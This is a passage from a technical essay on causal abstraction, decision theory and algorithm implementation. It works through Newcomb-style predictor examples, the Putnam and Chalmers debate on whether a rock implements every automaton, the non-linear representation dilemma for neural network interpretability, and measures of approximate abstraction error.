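Return to the opaque box, and suppose that the predictor double-checks bad news. It runs f once. If this run returns 0, it runs f again and deducts 10 dollars from the player's winnings to pay for the extra computing. It leaves the box empty only if both runs return 0. Let R1 and R2 be the predictor's two slots:

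- R1 = T
- R2 = T if R1=0, and "not in use" if R1=1
- A = T
- B = 1 if R1 or R2 is 1, and 0 otherwise
- U = 1,000,000 B + 1,000 (1 − A), minus 10 if R2 is in use

A hard joint setting gives every slot the same return value, including slots that would otherwise have stayed unused. In the context T=1, all the actual runs already return 1, so setting F to 1 should change nothing. But do(R1=1, R2=1, A=1) forces a second check that would not otherwise have happened, which costs the player 10 dollars. No acyclic high-level model can reproduce this effect.

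The functional player has a different intervention in mind, in which every run that occurs returns a. This intervention changes each slot's equation so that the slot holds a whenever the old equation would have put it in use, and stays unused otherwise. For R2, the new equation is "a if R1=0, and not in use if R1=1".

| Intervention | R1 | R2 | A | Payoff U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, with T=1 | 1 | not in use | 1 | 1,000,000 |
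| none, with T=0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 990 |
| do(R1=1, R2=1, A=1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 999,990 |
| whatever runs returns 1 | 1 | not in use | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| whatever runs returns 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 990 |

The last three rows are the same in both contexts. A high-level model with F = T, B = F and a payoff of 1,000,000 for F=1 and 990 for F=0 agrees with the low-level model in all six cases, provided do(F=a) means "whatever runs returns a". Jørgensen and colleagues complain that modellers often leave this step from actions to interventions implicit, and here it makes a difference of 10 dollars.

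The new intervention passes both tests for behaving like setting a variable. First, a later setting erases an earlier one. Applying "whatever runs returns 1" and then "whatever runs returns 0" has the same result as applying only the second, because the first changes what the slots return but not the conditions under which they are in use. Second, the intervention commutes with settings of variables outside the cell, such as the box, because the two interventions change different equations.

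"Whatever runs returns 0" is an interventional, although for this one model a soft intervention could install the same new equations. But suppose that someone has already disabled the double-check, so that R2 is never in use. The soft intervention would bring the second run back whenever R1=0, while the interventional would leave it disabled. A slot records both whether a run takes place and what it returns, and the interventional sets only what it returns.

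This also appears when an outside variable creates a loop. Suppose the high-level model includes a variable for whether the predictor has doubts. R1 determines its value, and doubts trigger R2, so a causal path leaves the cell for F and returns to it. But the doubts affect only whether R2 takes place, and F has the same value either way, so its equation need not mention them. In the transparent-box problem, by contrast, the box changes the input to the player's run and therefore what the run returns.

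With transparent boxes, setting F(full) to a means making whatever runs on "full" return a. P becomes a, and A(full) becomes a if the box is full and stays unused otherwise. Since the predictor always runs f on "full", F(full) always becomes a. But if the box is full, making whatever runs on "empty" return 0 leaves F(empty) at "not in use", whereas do(F(empty)=0) would make it 0. The high-level counterpart of this low-level intervention must therefore be conditional too, setting F(empty) to 0 only if something runs on "empty". The definition of exact transformation that Geiger and colleagues use permits this because it allows interventionals at both levels.

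### Recursive programs as causal diagrams

Some programs call themselves. A standard example is the factorial function, with f(0) = 1 and f(n) = n × f(n−1) for larger n. Wentworth proposes writing such programs as causal diagrams with symmetry. Each call is a box containing the test of whether n is 0, the subtraction, the multiplication and the next call, which is another box with the same contents, and so on without end. On the input 5, the sixth box receives 0 and returns 1 without using anything below it, so the program stops although the diagram is infinite.

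The repetition is the symmetry, and it makes a finite description possible. *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* notes that a program with finitely many lines and no limit on its running time must likewise visit some lines more than once.

In such a diagram, one can ask what f(5) would return if f(3) were 11. Replacing the output of the box that receives 3 with 11 makes the boxes above it compute 4 × 11 = 44 and 5 × 44 = 220, instead of the usual 120. Wentworth regards this as a main advantage, since it requires only an ordinary intervention on a calculation, and nobody has to imagine a world in which 3 × 2 × 1 is 11.

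The factorial program calls f(3) only once when computing f(5), which hides an ambiguity. The Fibonacci function, with f(1) = f(2) = 1 and f(n) = f(n−1) + f(n−2), calls f(3) twice, once directly and once when computing f(4). Normally f(3) is 2 and f(5) is 5.

| Intervention | f(4) | f(5) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 5 |
| the direct call of f(3) returns 11 | 3 | 14 |
| the call of f(3) inside f(4) returns 11 | 12 | 14 |
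| every call of f(3) returns 11 | 12 | 23 |

The diagram gives each call its own place and shows which boxes are copies of one another, but it doesn't determine whether "if f(3) were 11" refers to one copy or to all of them. With one variable for each input, the equations become F(4) = F(3) + F(2) and F(5) = F(4) + F(3), so do(F(3)=11) gives 23. A program that stores the result of f(3) and looks it up the second time also returns 23 if someone changes the result of its only run of f(3) to 11. The per-input model therefore gives the same answer for both programs, although they run f a different number of times.

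If a single variable F represented all the calls, it would appear on both sides of its own equation. Using one variable per input avoids this as long as each call passes on a different input and the chain of calls ends. If the factorial program starts with −1, the chain never reaches 0. The equations then have infinitely many solutions, because any number can be the first output if the later outputs are chosen to fit.

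The same thing can happen between a player and a predictor. Suppose that before f returns anything, it simulates the predictor, which runs f on the same problem. Merging the runs by input makes F depend on itself again. Keeping them separate gives an endless chain in which each run depends on the result of the next, which violates Ibeling and Icard's rule that a variable may depend only on earlier ones. In practice, neither machine returns a value.

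## Which physical systems count as running the algorithm

The cell for F has to contain every run of f and nothing else. So far we have simply stipulated which machines run f. Now suppose the predictor uses separately written software that always returns the same value as the player's program. If this counts as running f, then P is in the cell, do(F=1) fills the box, and the player takes one box. If it does not, the cell contains only A, do(F=1) does not change the forecast, and she earns 1,000 dollars more by taking both.

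The conditions for merging variables also allow a modeller to merge smoking and cancer in the lesion example, so they are not enough to determine which physical systems count as running the algorithm. The modeller needs a separate account of what it takes for a system to run an algorithm.

### A rock that runs every program

On a very simple account, a system runs an algorithm if someone can label its physical states with the algorithm's states so that the labels come up in the right order. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1988 how little this requires. His argument concerns finite-state automata, which have a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. It goes as follows:

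1. Take an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, "on" and "off".
2. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it, so its complete physical state is never exactly the same twice.
3. Divide the time into seven minutes. Let s1 be the set of all physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7.
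4. Label the states in s1, s3, s5 and s7 "on", and those in s2, s4 and s6 "off".
5. The rock now goes through on, off, on, off, on, off, on, exactly as the automaton does.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, so the rock would belong to the cell of every such program at once. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes John Searle's similar conclusion that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. Searle's example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar.

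### Counterfactuals and separate parts

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam's labels reproduce only a trace, the sequence of states on one occasion. A system that runs an automaton must also follow the automaton's transition rule in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered states that have no label. Nor does anything in the rock correspond to any states the automaton does not visit on this occasion. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) puts the same objection in terms of interventions, arguing that when someone merely imposes labels from outside, no lawful change in the object corresponds to setting one of the algorithm's variables.

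Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* replies to Chalmers with the weaker claim that every open system goes through the trace of an automaton over a finite period. That dispute is about whether computation could explain minds. A trace is clearly not enough for F, since a player who compares do(F=1) with do(F=0) needs to know what would follow from each, and a trace shows what followed from at most one of them.

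But many systems still qualify when counterfactuals are required. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes the rejoinder that even an automaton's full counterfactual structure can be found in a system if one may define the system's states freely. Chalmers himself describes an object that contains a clock, which reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial position begins a separate sequence, and one can label each sequence as the automaton's run from a different starting state. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore counts as running every automaton that takes no inputs.

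It is harder to label an object's states so that it counts as running an automaton with inputs, because the automaton's next state depends on what it receives. But an object that keeps a record of its inputs is in a different state after each series of inputs, and one can label each of these states with the state the automaton would be in. An object with a dial and such a record runs every automaton that gives the same outputs as the object for the same inputs. Chalmers compares a device that always outputs 0 with one that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first device also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running the prime test.

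Chalmers's remedy is to use automata whose states have several components. A physical system runs such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system, and the transition rules hold for every combination of component states. A contrived system can still meet these conditions if every component stores the entire history of all the components. But with three components, such a system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers would like to exclude these systems too, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move a value from place to place.

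### Running an algorithm as causal abstraction

Chalmers's separate regions resemble the cells of a constructive abstraction. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues use constructive abstraction to define implementation. On their definition, a system implements a computation if and only if the causal model of the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. A translation is a one-to-one redescription of the system's variables, such as a rotation of a layer of neurons.

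An ordinary rock does not count as running a sorting algorithm, because the abstraction has to hold when someone changes the input. If someone changes an unsorted list marked on one part of the rock, no other part changes to represent the new list in sorted order.

The definition requires more than an exact transformation. The modeller must start with a causal model of the physical system, so anyone who claims that a machine runs f also commits to a view of how the machine works. The low-level operations that correspond to setting the algorithm's variables must form an intervention algebra, which the translation guarantees. The translation must also come from a suitable class, such as the linear translations. Geiger and colleagues do not fix a single class, and they expect the right choice to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

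Which systems count as running the algorithm depends on which translations we allow. If we allow complicated ones, Geiger and colleagues' two circuits for comparing pairs of bits run the same algorithm, although only one has a variable for whether the last two bits match. Many people would deny that both circuits run it, but Geiger and colleagues think these people actually doubt whether the algorithm explains the circuit without that variable well.

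### Any algorithm on any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens without any restriction on the translations. They prove that every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every neural network that solves the task, if the only interventions are interchange interventions and the following assumptions hold:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
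- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that makes the network give that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron and leave one spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

The proof constructs the translation layer by layer. For each layer, it first recodes the states the layer reaches so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state, which is possible because there are only countably many such states and uncountably many real numbers. Every coordinate then contains enough information to work out any variable of the algorithm.

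Suppose a researcher copies one coordinate from the run on a source input into the run on a base input. If the two states differ, the result is usually a combination that the layer never reaches by itself. Its coordinates still identify both the source and the base, so they determine what the algorithm would output after the swap. The translation has to map this combination to a network state, but any unused state will do, so the proof picks one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The translation therefore already includes the algorithm's response to the swap, and the network only has to be able to produce each output.

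Sutter and colleagues also trained translations of this kind on small networks that solved the hierarchical equality task almost perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, but with linear maps it fell substantially in the third layer for the algorithms that compare pairs. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs, even on untrained networks with random weights.

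They obtained more extreme results with Pythia language models. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size at 100% accuracy. The maps also aligned it with the two smaller models after training, although less accurately than before.

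These untrained models do not solve the task, so they violate the theorem's last assumption. They do not run the algorithm under any definition that also tests them without a swap. Copying a state from a run on one input into another run on the same input changes nothing, so a model that gives the wrong answer without a swap fails this test whichever map is used. The perfect scores must therefore come from swaps between different inputs.

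### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

One response is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem does not hold. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only with training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The most complex maps were nearly perfect throughout. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. A linear map would also miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern and the symbol's position in the pattern's size.

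One could instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers tried this with probes, for example by controlling for how much a probe can memorise, but never agreed on the right balance. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose one for alignment maps either. The dilemma in their title is that linear maps may miss part of the algorithm, while unrestricted maps can find any algorithm.

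Testing a map on new kinds of input is more informative than testing it on ordinary held-out examples, because many of the complex maps that Sutter and colleagues trained passed the ordinary test. When they trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The map had not found a variable that the model used for names in general.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem assigns to it, since the translation shows how to control the network through the algorithm's variables. They think a good explanation must do more and predict what a system does in new situations. For example, if a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict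 how language models would handle new versions of a task. They also write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary interventions even with multi-layered reversible networks, but this was true only of the algorithm that copies the first input, where accuracy stayed near 50%, while the maps learned the other algorithms well.

For F, the theorem implies that if translations are unrestricted, any two networks that meet the assumptions and compute the same function also run all the same algorithms. "Runs the same algorithm" then means no more than "computes the same function", as it did for Chalmers's devices with a dial and a record of inputs. The theorem still cannot bring a network that computes a different function into the cell, because the network's outputs have to be right.

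### Same text, same algorithm or same function

There are at least three criteria for whether two machines run the same program. Under the text criterion, they must execute the same program text. Under the algorithm criterion, they must go through corresponding steps, but the hardware, programming language and encoding may differ. Under the function criterion, their outputs only have to match for every input.

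The text criterion also has to specify the language, because the same text can return different values in different languages. The expression 7/2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3, even when neither machine has a fault.

Comparing bubble sort with selection sort shows how the algorithm and function criteria differ. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list and swaps it into position 1, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into position 2, and so on. Both programs turn 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, but their outputs would differ if someone overwrote position 1 with a 9 after the first pass.

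| Program | List after pass 1 | List after the change | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 2, 1, 3 | 9, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 9 |
| Selection sort | 1, 2, 3 | 9, 2, 3 | 9, 2, 3 |

Bubble sort compares all the entries again on the next pass and moves the 9 to the end. Selection sort never returns to position 1, so the 9 stays there. A causal model of bubble sort's passes is therefore wrong for selection sort if we read the list directly from memory. The model is correct for a version of bubble sort written in another language, even if that version stores every number in a different code, provided the merge maps decode the numbers.

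Suppose someone ran bubble sort on 3, 2, 1 yesterday and saved the answer, and a device looks it up today. The device displays 1, 2, 3 without comparing or swapping any numbers. If the program accepts only finitely many lists, a larger table could store the answer for every one. That table would compute the same function as bubble sort, though the sorting happened earlier.

| System | Same text | Same algorithm | Same function |
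|---|---|---|---|
| The bubble sort text on another machine | yes | yes | yes |
| Bubble sort rewritten in another language | no | yes | yes |
| Selection sort | no | no | yes |
| A table of saved answers for all inputs | no | no | yes |
| One saved answer | no | no | no |

The last row depends on the range of inputs. If 3, 2, 1 is the only input that matters, the saved answer computes the right function, and so does a sign with "1, 2, 3" painted on it. The function criterion is demanding only if it covers inputs that the machines do not actually receive, so it is again a requirement about counterfactuals.

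### A predictor that looks up an old answer

Suppose the predictor looks up what f returned when someone ran it on the same problem last week, instead of running f itself. Let E be the return value of that earlier run. Without faults, the equations are E = T, P = E, A = T and B = P. The cell for F then contains E and A, but not the record P, which is an effect of F. The joint setting do(E=1, A=1) makes P equal 1 and fills the box, so the player still takes one box.

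Counting the record as a run makes a difference only if copying can fail. Suppose the copy is wrong 1% of the time. If P were in the cell, the values in the cell would sometimes disagree, and F would then have no value. With P outside the cell, the high-level model includes the chance of an error between F and the box. The expected payoff is 990,000 dollars for do(F=1) and 11,000 dollars for do(F=0), where the box is full by mistake 1% of the time.

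The function criterion creates this problem by including a complete table of answers in the cell. The text and algorithm criteria exclude the table, and they still preserve the connection between the player's choice and the box as long as the cell includes the earlier run.

A machine that belongs to a cell when it works has to stay in it when it malfunctions, because a cell must contain the same variables in every context. Geiger and colleagues' account treats errors differently. On their account, a network that errs on one pair of shapes is, strictly speaking, implementing a slightly different algorithm that includes the error, although the simpler algorithm may explain the network better. If a machine similarly stopped running f as soon as it returned the wrong value, runs of f would agree by definition, but nobody could tell which machines belong to the cell without first checking their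 outputs.

### Whether causal abstraction can choose

Each criterion corresponds to a causal model at a different level of detail. For the text criterion, the model could have variables for the current line of the program and the contents of memory. For the algorithm criterion, it could have variables for the list after each pass, and for the function criterion, it could have variables for only the input and output. A working machine that runs bubble sort fits all three models. Geiger and colleagues give a similar series from machine learning, in which stochastic gradient descent is a general method for training networks, Adam is a more specific version of it, and an implementation of Adam also fixes details such as the learning rate.

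Chalmers makes the related point that one computer implements many automata at once, and that whether it implements a given automaton is an objective matter. Once we have settled which translations are allowed, we can use causal abstraction to test whether a machine fits a given model, but not to determine which model we mean by "f".

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence using the function criterion, the most inclusive of the three. It can be hard to apply because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. In some cases, though, a player may be able to prove that her program and the predictor's always return the same value without knowing what that value is. She can then exclude every context in which they differ and still keep both T=0 and T=1. The two return values pass the test for merging with whole-cell settings, just as they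 would if both machines ran the same text.

A modeller who uses the text criterion instead leaves the predictor's software out of the cell, and F is then another name for A. This model also passes the test, even the strictest one, because a model that only renames a variable is a strong abstraction, whereas no two-valued F that merges P and A is. If we always preferred the cell that gives the stronger abstraction, we would choose the one that contains only the player's own run, and functional decision theory would give the same advice as causal decision theory.

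## Measuring how far an abstraction fails

Real machines make mistakes, and the stricter definitions rule out F whether the predictor's machine errs once in a billion runs or every other run, even though a player would treat those two machines very differently. Graded measures distinguish the machines by measuring the size of the error.

Suppose the predictor's machine is unreliable. An engineer who overwrites both output registers also overwrites any wrong output, so let her act earlier and edit the shared program text to return a, which is 1 or 0. The player's machine then returns a, but the predictor's run returns the wrong value with probability e. The text T is now an endogenous variable, and ω translates do(T=a) into do(F=a). The high-level model is the same as before, with F taken from the player's run and no allowance for faults. (The modeller has to choose this ω by hand, as in an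 exact transformation. The derived map would treat the edit as the empty intervention, because fixing the text leaves every combination of return values open.)

| Program returns | Predictor's run | Probability | Actual payoff | Payoff in the high-level model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 − e | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 1 | wrong | e | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | right | 1 − e | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
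| 0 | wrong | e | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

For either edit, the high-level model's expected payoff is off by 1,000,000e dollars, which is 10,000 dollars when the fault rate e is 1%. The worst error is 1,000,000 dollars, however rare the faults are.

### Worst cases and averages

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from a distance d between high-level states. For every allowed intervention i and context u, they compare the states at the end of the two routes. The error of the high-level model is the largest distance they find:

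max over i and u of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(c(u), ω(i))).

Here c is a surjective context map that minimizes this maximum. If the maximum is at most α, the high-level model is a τ-α approximate abstraction. When α = 0, it is an ordinary τ-abstraction.

The modeller chooses the distance. In one of their examples, a researcher who does not care about wrong predictions of gender gives that variable a weight of 0, and another does the same for height. Strictly speaking, a weight of 0 breaks their rule that different states are always a positive distance apart. In Newcomb's problem, the natural distance is the difference in payoff. The worst-case distance is then 1,000,000 dollars, and no choice of c can reduce it, because do(F=1) yields 1,000,000 in every context of the high-level model.

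If the contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the error over contexts but still take the worst intervention. In the example, this gives 1,000,000e. For people who only mind serious errors, they also define the probability, under the worst intervention, of an error of at least β. This is e for any β up to 1,000,000.

### Where the error comes from

Beckers and colleagues argue that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Their main example is a climate model that reduces maps of Pacific wind and sea temperature to two coarse variables. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, but the model's predictions are imperfect. Another example is the ideal gas law. One first pretends that the particles collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replaces their kinetic energy with temperature, which is an abstraction.

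The faulty predictor fits the same pattern, since one first ignores the faults and then merges the runs. Beckers and colleagues prove that every approximate abstraction with separate cells splits into a change to the low-level equations followed by an exact abstraction. Doing the exact abstraction first can be impossible. Suppose X2 copies X1, X3 copies X2, and the modeller merges X1 with X3. Setting the merged variable changes X2, and setting X2 changes the merged variable, so an exact high-level model would need a causal loop.

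Their probabilistic measures account for uncertainty about the context, such as whether a fault occurs, and about which low-level intervention carries out the high-level one. A person who sets a room to 70°F could in principle do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly spread the heat evenly. The measures therefore allow an intervention distribution, which assigns a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. The error is averaged over both kinds of uncertainty, and the measure uses the high-level intervention with the largest average.

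For F, the intervention distribution can matter more than the faults. Suppose the machines never err, and the original text returns 1 with probability q. With probability 1 − w, do(F=a) means editing the shared text, and with probability w it means overwriting only the player's register. The expected payoffs are

- 1,000,000(1 − w) + 1,000,000wq for do(F=1)
- 1,000 + 1,000,000wq for do(F=0).

The difference is 999,000 − 1,000,000w, so taking one box is better when w is below 0.999. Setting w = 1 gives the causal decision theorist's comparison.

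### How much error a choice can tolerate

Return to a faulty predictor and edits to the shared text. The true expected payoff is 1,000,000(1 − e) if the program returns 1 and 1,000 + 1,000,000e if it returns 0. Returning 1 is better as long as

1,000,000(1 − e) > 1,000 + 1,000,000e,

which means 2,000,000e < 999,000, or e < 0.4995. The high-level model therefore recommends the right choice even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

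Suppose a model's figure for each option's expected payoff is off by at most δ. The option it ranks first is the best one if it leads by more than 2δ, because its true payoff can be at most δ lower than the model's figure and a rival's at most δ higher. In the example, faults shift the payoffs in these directions, making returning 1 worse and returning 0 better. At a fault rate of 1%, 2δ is $20,000, well below the lead of $999,000.

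A player who wants the highest expected payoff should therefore compare the error in each option's expected payoff with half the lead. The worst-case error of 1,000,000 doesn't help her, because it is the same at a fault rate of 1% as at 60%, where the recommendation is wrong. But a player who cannot afford to leave with nothing has reason to look at the worst case, because taking one box pays 0 if the predictor errs, whereas taking both always pays at least 1,000.

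Even a small error can reverse the high-level model's recommendation when the payoffs are close. If the opaque box held 1,020 dollars instead of a million, the model would still recommend taking one box, by 20 dollars. At a fault rate of 1%, each of the model's expected payoffs is off by only 10.20 dollars, but taking one box is now worth 1,009.80 dollars and taking both is worth 1,010.20.

In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use a similar bound to run fewer computationally demanding simulations. In their experiment, a health authority must choose which community to lock down during an epidemic. It first tries each option in a coarse simulator that needs little computation and discards those that fall too far behind the best, then compares the rest in the detailed simulator. The threshold for discarding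 an option is twice the sum of two errors, one for the mismatch between the two routes and one for any distortion of the rewards by the state map. The authors prove that the option corresponding to the truly best one never falls behind by more than this threshold, although the errors may be unknown in practice.

The 2-Wasserstein distance measures the mismatch by how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, with long moves counting extra. For a predictor with fault rate e, the distance is 1,000,000√e, which is 100,000 when e is 1%. The threshold is then 200,000, so the rule discards taking both boxes. It does so only up to a fault rate of 24.95%, because squaring the distances makes the rule more conservative than a comparison of expected payoffs.

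### Averages depend on the tests

The measures so far fit a general scheme from Geiger and colleagues. One chooses a function that scores how similar or how far apart two high-level states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, that reduces the scores to one number. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such number. (They require the result to lie above a cutoff, which suits a similarity score. A distance has to lie below one.)

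In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the low-level model adds any two whole numbers, while the high-level model adds only multiples of 10. The first route adds the numbers and then rounds the sum down to a multiple of 10, and the second rounds each number down before adding. For 18 and 27, the first route gives 45, rounded down to 40, and the second gives 10 + 20 = 30. The routes differ by 10 whenever the last digits sum to at least 10, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. If all pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, which matches the figure they report.

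The maps printed in the paper do not fit this description. They use the symbol %, which normally means the remainder after division, so 18 would become 8, but the high-level variables can only be 0, 10, 20 and so on. The correct map rounds down to a multiple of 10. The remainders give the same mean because rounding down removes the remainder from each number. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 10, with 5 rounded up, would give a mean of 2.5.

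The mean error of 4.5 also depends on which numbers one tests. It is 0 if they all end in a digit from 0 to 4, and 10 if they all end in a digit from 5 to 9.

The same is true of F. The table uses a fault rate of 1% and assumes that the original program is equally likely to return 1 or 0.

| Interventions in the test | Mean payoff error | Largest payoff error |
|---|---|---|
| always edit the shared text | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
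| edit the text in 1 test out of 10, otherwise overwrite both registers | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| always overwrite both registers | 0 | 0 |
| overwrite only the player's register in 1 test out of 100, otherwise both | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

Interventions that overwrite both registers never produce a mismatch, so testing more of them can bring the mean error arbitrarily close to 0 without making the predictor more reliable. The largest error depends only on which interventions are tested, not on how often each is tested.

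The result can also depend on the scoring function. Asiaee tested a network that recognises digits and found that three scoring functions gave indistinguishable results when the tests swapped at most a fifth of the neurons on average. When the tests swapped half, one reduced network scored 0.67 if he counted only changed answers, but 0.58 if he compared the probabilities it gave to each answer.

Some tests also fail to disturb the variables that matter. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares over thirty measures on simulated systems that range from a gas to a microprocessor. Each system came with a correct high-level model and deliberately broken versions. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished the correct model from the broken ones, and only if the tests also disturbed variables that the high-level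 model leaves out. Suppose a modeller reads F from the player's run and treats the predictor's run as irrelevant. If a test sets P at random, the high-level model will be wrong about the box's contents half the time, for a mean error of 500,000 dollars. If P and A are both in the cell for F, neither is left out, so this test doesn't disturb them.

### Errors along a chain of models

Researchers often simplify a model in several steps and compare each version only with the one before. This is safe only if small errors at each step guarantee a small error overall. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of error, does not provide this guarantee.

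In one example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room on a scale from 1 to 100. One simplification drops the effect of one air conditioner, and a second also drops the effect of the other. When both air conditioners are at their highest setting, the divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 between the original model and the final one. The chance of a temperature above 1 is 39% in the original model and about 1% in the final one. (The paper prints 0.01%, which does not match its formulas.) The paper also constructs cases in which the error of each step is arbitrarily small but the overall error is arbitrarily large.

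They use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw an outcome from the high-level model or from the low-level one, translating any low-level outcome into high-level terms. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin toss, and the distance is the square root of the divergence. The error of an abstraction is the largest such distance over all ways of setting high-level variables, where each high-level setting comes with a probability distribution over low-level settings. In the example, the errors are now 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 overall.

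Rischel and Weichwald prove that the overall error is never more than the sum of the errors at each step. This holds because the distance between two distributions is never greater than the total distance by way of a third, and passing both distributions through the same process never increases the distance between them.

The second property can fail for distances such as the difference in payoff. Beckers and colleagues therefore multiply the low-level error by k, the largest factor by which the state map stretches distances between the states in question. Suppose we measure low-level distance by counting the variables that differ. A wrong prediction changes three variables (the prediction, the box and the payoff), so the low-level distance is 3. The high-level distance is 1,000,000 dollars, so k is 1,000,000/3, or about 333,333.

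If we measure the error in dollars at every level, no stretching occurs. Suppose the two-run model includes the 1% fault rate but ignores a 0.1% chance that the predictor's machine misreads its own register. The average error is 1,000 dollars for the step from the circuits to P and A, and 10,000 dollars for the step to F, so the total is at most 11,000 dollars. If faults and misreadings are independent, the total is 10,980 dollars, because a misreading occasionally undoes a fault.

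A drawback of the Jensen-Shannon distance is that it does not depend on the stakes. For a fault rate of 1%, it is about 0.07 whether the opaque box can hold $1,000,000 or $1,020, but the high-level model leads to a good choice in the first case and a bad one in the second. Rischel and Weichwald intend their measure for models whose future use is unknown. They write that if we know the task, we can directly evaluate the actions a model leads us to choose.

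### Estimating the error from tests

Méloux and colleagues average over interventions partly because an average is easier to estimate from a sample than a worst case. For most of their systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken model. But if a model is wrong in a proportion p of cases, the number of interventions needed grows in proportion to 1/p. They checked this with small networks that rank the numbers in a list, using a high-level model that was wrong only when the smallest number came first. Longer lists needed proportionally more interventions, because the smallest number comes first less often in a longer list.

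At a fault rate of 1%, 30 independent edits to the shared program would have a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of revealing no mismatch, in which case the estimated payoff error would be 0. A 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch requires 299 independent tests.

A player in Newcomb's problem needs far fewer tests, because she only needs to know that the fault rate is below 0.4995. If the rate were 0.4995 or higher, the probability of five tests in a row without a mismatch would be at most 0.5005⁵, or about 3%. With 1,020 dollars at stake, the fault rate has to be below 0.98%, and the same standard of evidence requires 305 tests without a mismatch.

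Testers can also target suspected failures, as long as they correct for oversampling them. Asiaee mixes the intended distribution over interventions with one that favours suspected failures, then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the intended distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. Suppose single-run settings make up 1% of the intended tests, and a tester deliberately picks one half the time. They then make up 50.5% of the sample, so each counts for 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and every other test counts for 2. This method finds failures faster, but it can take more tests to establish a given level of accuracy. Asiaee needed 131 targeted tests instead of 64 ordinary ones to establish that his best reduced digit network was at least 90% accurate under mild swaps.

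A modeller who has estimated the fault rate can build it into the high-level model. When an abstraction loses information that matters, Xia and Bareinboim similarly split a low-level variable into a part that the high-level model keeps and a part that it treats as random. For the faulty predictor, the random part is whether a fault occurs, so B equals F with probability 0.99. The high-level model then gives the correct expected payoffs, as it did for the predictor that sometimes miscopied an old answer, but only while the fault rate stays at 1%.

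The same problem arises when a program learns an abstraction from data, since conditions may change after training. The program also needs a definite error to minimise. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the worst case over interventions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* averages over interventions, for practical reasons, but takes the worst case over all distributions of contexts within a chosen range of the observed one. If the fault rate of the original predictor might rise from 1% to 3%, this error is 30,000 dollars instead of 10,000. If the range includes every possible fault rate, the error is 1,000,000 dollars, since the predictor could then always be wrong.

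## Setting the runs of a program and changing a function's value

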